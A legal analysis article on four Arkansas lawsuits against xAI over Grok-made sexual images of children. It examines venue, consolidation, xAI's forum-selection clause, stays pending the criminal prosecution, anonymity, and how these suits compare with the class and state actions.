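The fourth suit will probably stay in the Western District of Arkansas, at least for trial. xAI's terms of service require disputes to be heard in Texas, but xAI would struggle to enforce them against a child who never accepted them. Potts Law Firm has asked a panel of federal judges to consolidate AI lawsuits from around the country, which could still move the case. A federal statute may also require a pause until Bloodworth's prosecution is over. No order in any of the four Arkansas cases had become public by early December.

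### Little Rock or Fayetteville?

The firm filed its two July suits in Little Rock, in the Eastern District of Arkansas, and its two August suits in the Western District, which includes Bentonville. It hasn't explained the change. Convenience may be enough to explain it, since the detectives and the seized devices are about 200 miles from Little Rock.

Federal venue law lets a plaintiff sue where a substantial part of the events took place. For a child whose photographs Bloodworth allegedly altered, that would likely be the Western District. xAI could object to the Little Rock suits on this ground, though venue there may be proper for another reason, such as the companies' business in the Eastern District. Under section 1404(a) of the federal judicial code, a judge can also transfer a case to another suitable district for the convenience of the parties and witnesses.

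If all four suits ended up in one district, a judge could consolidate them under Rule 42 of the federal civil rules, which covers cases that share a question of law or fact. The judge might order only a common schedule and shared hearings, or might order a single trial. Each child's case would keep its separate identity, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Hall v. Hall* (2018). Consolidation would spare the families a lot of duplicate work in getting xAI's internal records. A joint trial would be harder to get for the 16-year-old, because xAI would object to jurors hearing about Bloodworth in a case with no stated link to him.

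The initials on the first suit match Judge Lee P. Rudofsky in Little Rock, and those on the third match Judge Timothy L. Brooks in Fayetteville. Potts Law Firm gives no initials for the fourth, but courts often assign related cases to the same judge.

xAI could also ask to move the cases to California for the convenience of its staff. The Eighth Circuit ordered a transfer from Arkansas to California in *In re Apple* (2010), but the plaintiff there was a Taiwanese company with no real connection to Arkansas. Local families suing over local events are in a much better position to keep their choice of court.

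### Could one judge get all the Grok cases?

Section 1407 of the judicial code lets a panel of seven federal judges send similar cases from different districts to one judge, who handles everything before trial. Potts Law Firm announced on 5 October that it had asked the panel to do this (*Potts Law Firm Asks Federal Panel to Consolidate Nationwide Artificial Intelligence Litigation*, Hispanic PR Wire, 2026). "Artificial Intelligence Litigation" in the title could mean the Grok cases alone or suits against several companies. The firm presumably wants its own Arkansas suits included.

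The panel grants most requests to consolidate suits. Dechert's *Product Liability Litigation And The 2025 Judicial Panel On Multidistrict Litigation* (2026) reports 21 approvals out of 32 requests in 2025, and notes that a shared Section 230 defence weighed in favour of consolidation. xAI is likely to raise that defence in every Grok case. But individuals had brought little more than a dozen suits over Grok's sexual images by late November. By comparison, the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2025) brought together 31 child exploitation suits against Roblox in twelve districts, and the panel knew of 48 more. The facts of the Grok suits also differ, since some plaintiffs complain of pictures that Grok posted publicly on X and others of files that one man allegedly made in private.

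If the panel consolidated the cases in San José, where several already are, the judge would still apply Arkansas law to the families' state claims but would normally follow the Ninth Circuit on federal questions, including Section 230. The Ninth Circuit would probably suit the families better because it has more case law on product design and on companies that help create content.

Any case still pending after the pretrial stage would return to Arkansas for trial under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Lexecon v. Milberg Weiss* (1998). Most consolidated cases settle or fail before then. The panel hears requests about every two months, so it would normally hear one from early October in early December. A decision may come soon.

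### Can xAI's terms send a child to Texas?

In *Atlantic Marine v. U.S. District Court* (2013), the Supreme Court held that federal courts must enforce a valid forum-selection clause in all but exceptional cases, giving no weight to the plaintiff's choice of court. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid* (2026) quotes two versions of xAI's clause. The 2025 version sends disputes to courts in Tarrant County, which includes Fort Worth. The 10 April 2026 version names the federal court for the Northern District of Texas and the state courts of Wichita and Tarrant Counties.

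Since November 2024, X Corp. has directed its users to bring lawsuits in the Northern District of Texas, KQED reports, although its Bastrop headquarters are outside that district. Goldman, the Santa Clara law professor, told KQED this was "a form of judge shopping".

The Arkansas children's best argument is that they never accepted the contract, though courts sometimes hold outsiders to a forum clause. In *Marano Enterprises v. Z-Teca Restaurants* (2001), the Eighth Circuit held that a clause can bind an outsider so closely related to the dispute that he should have expected to be bound. The outsider in that case was a businessman connected with a company that had signed the contract. A child in a school portrait has no comparable connection with a stranger's Grok account and gained nothing from it.

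The answer is less clear if the child has an X account. X accepts users from the age of 13, so the 16-year-old may well have one, and X Corp. is a defendant in his case. Children can usually cancel contracts, but in *E.K.D. v. Facebook* (2012) a federal court in Illinois enforced Facebook's forum clause against teenagers because they had kept using the site. The boy's lawyers could reply that his use of X is unrelated to a picture someone else made of him. Much would depend on how X's terms define the disputes they cover.

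### What have judges done with the clause?

X Corp. has often succeeded in having suits transferred when the plaintiff was a user of X. In *Williams v. X Corp* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Alabama sent a registered user's suit to Texas. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did the same in *Anthony Trupia v. X Corp. et al* (2026), though the plaintiff there had not opposed the transfer.

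On 23 June, a federal judge in New York also enforced the clause against Ashley St. Clair, who had sued xAI there. PPC Land reports that she had conceded seeing the terms. The judge then refused to delay the transfer while she asked an appeals court to intervene, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026).

On 13 August Judge Beth Labson Freeman in San José ruled against xAI in a privacy suit brought by a Grok user, Austin Skaggs, finding that he had never agreed to the clause. The sign-up page mentioned the terms in grey type at the bottom, below four sign-up buttons and a line meant for existing users. The chat screen had a similar notice, with links that weren't underlined. Freeman accepted that somebody who opens an account and uses it regularly should expect some terms to apply, but held that xAI had not made these conspicuous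 enough.

*Skaggs* makes it even harder to see how xAI's terms could bind a child who never opened the site. It could also weaken xAI's suit against Bloodworth. Skaggs signed up in September 2025 and Bloodworth allegedly did in March 2026, so both may have seen the same page. If a Texas judge agreed with Freeman about that page, xAI might have no contract under which to claim its legal costs. But Freeman applied California contract law, and another judge in the same courthouse could read the page differently.

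The most relevant ruling for the Arkansas families came on 28 September, when Judge P. Casey Pitts refused to pause the January class action (No. 5:26-cv-00772) or transfer it to Texas (Konnath, 2026). xAI had argued that the three of the four plaintiffs who use X had each twice clicked "Got it" on a notice about updated terms and had kept using X through June. It also argued that three judges in the same district had already enforced X's clause.

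The plaintiffs' lawyers answered that xAI had produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen and had not specified which plaintiff saw which one. They also objected that X had revised its terms during the lawsuit. One plaintiff had joined in March 2009, when the terms did not bind users to future revisions.

The fourth plaintiff is in almost the same position as the Arkansas children. She is not alleged to use X, and says that a relative used Grok to alter pictures of her as a minor, which nobody posted on X. Without an account, she had no terms to accept, so xAI would have needed to show that Texas was the more convenient place. She stayed in the court she had chosen, but the outcome alone doesn't show how Pitts reasoned about either group. He may have found the users' consent unproved, or been unwilling to split the case by sending three plaintiffs to Texas and keeping the fourth.

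xAI has tried a more aggressive approach with St. Clair, suing her in Texas for breaking its terms by going to court in New York. Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026) lists the case before Judge Reed O'Connor, who also has the Harwood case, and reports that she called it "jurisdictional bullying". On 20 October the court refused to dismiss it, according to Clough (2026), in *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit*. That means xAI's allegations could amount to a breach if they are true, not that St. Clair broke a contract. In late November she was opposing a judgment without trial on the ground that she had never signed one, as Brewer (2026), in *Ashley St. Clair Says Summary Judgment Improper In XAI Suit*, reported.

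A child without an account has no contract to breach, but Potts Law Firm has good reason to check whether its clients or their parents have X or Grok accounts, because xAI could try the same tactic on them.

### Must the suits wait for Bloodworth's trial?

Section 3509(k) of the federal criminal code requires a judge to pause a civil suit over "injury to the person of a child" while a criminal case is pending, if the criminal case arises from the same occurrence and the child is the victim. The pause ends when the trial court finishes with the criminal case, even if there is an appeal. Section 1595(b) contains a similar rule for trafficking suits, but it also applies during a criminal investigation.

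Arkansas is prosecuting Bloodworth, and it isn't settled whether section 3509(k) applies to state prosecutions as well as federal ones. The words "a criminal action" are broad enough to include them, and in *Doe v. Francis* (2005) a federal court in Florida paused a suit because of a state case. But most of section 3509 regulates how federal courts treat child witnesses. Subsection (k) also forbids any mention of the civil suit during the criminal proceeding, and Congress would probably have been clearer if it had meant to bind state judges. Section 1595(b) has the same ambiguity. A judge who reads either provision literally could well pause the suit.

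xAI could ask for one even though nobody has charged it with a crime, since neither provision is limited to suits against the accused. It has already tried in San José. The January complaint contained no trafficking claim when it was filed, so the request there presumably relied on section 3509(k). Pitts's refusal may not help the Arkansas families much. The section defines a child as someone under 18, and the fourth plaintiff in San José appears to be an adult now, while all four Arkansas plaintiffs are still minors.

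The rule also depends on whose pictures the prosecution covers, so one family's suit might have to stop while another's continues. There is no public list of the children behind the 200 or more counts. If the 16-year-old's photographs are unrelated to Bloodworth, the teenager's case would have no reason to wait for this prosecution. It could then produce the first ruling of the four suits, even though it was announced last.

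A trafficking claim would make delay more likely because section 1595(b) would also apply. That claim is weak for the Arkansas families anyway, and it may not be worth the risk.

Even if neither section applies, a judge has a general power to pause a case and may do so here. Bloodworth is an obvious witness, but he could refuse to answer questions that might incriminate him. Prosecutors may also not want to release seized devices before the trial. A judge could address both problems by letting the families start with xAI's records, which don't depend on Bloodworth's cooperation.

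No trial date has been reported, and a contested criminal case with this many counts could easily last well into 2027, though a guilty plea could end it within weeks. A long pause would be hardest on the families if evidence were lost, and xAI's 12-month retention period for the data behind its report could end during the pause. A company facing a lawsuit has a separate duty to preserve relevant evidence, so xAI should still keep the data, but the families would be wise to ask for a preservation order before any pause begins.

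### Can the families stay anonymous?

Federal rules require a complaint to name the parties but let a child be identified by initials. Parents are a harder case because a parent's name would usually identify the child. The Eighth Circuit held in *Cajune v. Independent School District 194* (2024) that a party may use a pseudonym only if the need for anonymity outweighs the public's interest in open courts. Sexual abuse images of a child are about as strong a reason for anonymity as a court is likely to see.

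xAI has contested the point even so. In May it asked the San José court to make the plaintiffs in the January class action use their real names, arguing that they had not shown a need for pseudonyms, according to Law360's *DOE v. X.AI Corp. et al* (2026). The judge refused on 30 July. Kim (2026), in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*, reports that he found their fears of harm and retaliation reasonable. The ruling doesn't bind an Arkansas judge, but most of those plaintiffs complained of altered pictures of themselves as adults, and the argument for protecting a six-year-old is stronger.

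Although a pseudonym hides a family's identity from the public, xAI will need to know who the child is, and probably to see the original photograph, to search its records. A judge would normally restrict who else may see that information. In a city the size of Bentonville, details such as a child's age and school could also identify the child, so the families may ask the court to seal some documents or close parts of hearings. The San José plaintiffs asked for a closed courtroom whenever the argument might reveal who they were.

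### How do the other suits compare?

Both main class actions are in San José. The January complaint combines product and negligence claims with defamation and privacy claims (Watwe, 2026, *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*). The March case is limited to people whom Grok depicted as children.

| Route | Who sues, and for whom | What they seek | Stage in early December 2026 |
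|---|---|---|---|
| Four Arkansas suits | Each child, through parents, for that child alone | Damages and other relief | No public ruling |
| January class action, No. 5:26-cv-00772 | Four people, for everyone Grok depicted in a sexualised image without consent, with a South Carolina subclass | Damages | Judge refused to pause or transfer it |
| March class action, No. 5:26-cv-02246 | Five people, for those whose real images as minors Grok used to produce sexually explicit content, with a Tennessee subclass | Damages, punitive damages and an order for better safeguards | Amended in July; no class certified |
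| Virginia | The attorney general, for the state and its consumers | An injunction, restitution, surrender of profits and civil penalties | Filed in Richmond on 23 November |
| Oregon | The attorney general, under the state's consumer protection law | Remedies under that law | Filed in Multnomah County on 23 November |

The March case also has a parallel class against Stability AI, covering images made with apps built on its models. In August, O'Brien (2026) reported in *Two firms take on AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that two law firms were asking to lead the litigation in San José. The court may therefore be moving towards handling some of these cases together, whatever the national panel decides.

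The state suits are the least likely to result in money for a child. Virginia is seeking up to $2,500 for each wilful violation, plus up to $1,000 per violation in investigative costs. Fox 5 DC reports that devices in the state downloaded the Grok app 986,624 times between January 2025 and September 2026. If each download counted as a wilful violation, the penalties would come to almost $2.5 billion. A court is very unlikely to count that way, but the figure shows why the company has to take the suit seriously. The penalties would go to the state, and restitution would go to consumers of Grok, a group that doesn't include a child whose photograph a stranger uploaded.

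State attorneys general have some procedural advantages. They never accepted xAI's terms, and the federal panel has no power over cases in state courts. They also don't have to prove that a particular file came from Grok, since they are suing over what the companies told the public and how they designed the product. Company representatives met Virginia officials before the suit but declined to sign a voluntary promise to comply with the law, so a quick settlement seems unlikely. If Virginia obtains internal messages about Grok's safeguards, the Arkansas families will want them too. A final judgment against xAI could stop it from disputing the same facts again, though an Arkansas judge would have discretion over that.

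### Are the Arkansas children already in a class?

Based on their allegations, all four Arkansas children fit both proposed classes. Lieff Cabraser (2026) described the class in the March case as everyone in the United States whose real images as minors Grok had altered into sexualised ones. The amended complaint kept the class nationwide, according to the firm's July announcement. A child doesn't need to have used Grok or signed anything to be a member.

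For now, the suit has no legal effect on people who have not joined it. A judge has to certify a class before the outcome can bind them, as the Supreme Court explained in *Smith v. Bayer* (2011). Certification for damages is far from certain, because the lawyers must show that questions common to the class outweigh individual ones. xAI will say that every image needs its own inquiry into whether it is CSAM, whom it shows and which program made it. The fixed $150,000 under Section 2255 makes certification easier, since the court wouldn't have to measure each child's distress.

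If a judge certified a damages class, its members would receive notice and a deadline for opting out. A family that opted out would keep its own lawsuit and lawyers. It would not be bound if the class lost, but it would get nothing from a class settlement. A family that stayed in would normally have to accept the result and give up its separate claim. Having already sued doesn't reliably count as opting out, so Potts Law Firm should still send in the required form. Members usually have no right to opt out of a class that seeks only an order changing how Grok works.

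The three families with a stated link to Bentonville seem better off suing on their own. They can draw on a police investigation, and a family might win much more from a jury than from a settlement divided among thousands. The 16-year-old's choice is harder if no such investigation found his pictures, because he might have to pay to have them traced to Grok. In a class action the lead lawyers would cover most of the shared costs, but he would probably still need some proof that Grok made the images before he could collect. He has time to decide, because in 2022 Congress abolished the time limit for Section 2255 claims that had not already expired.
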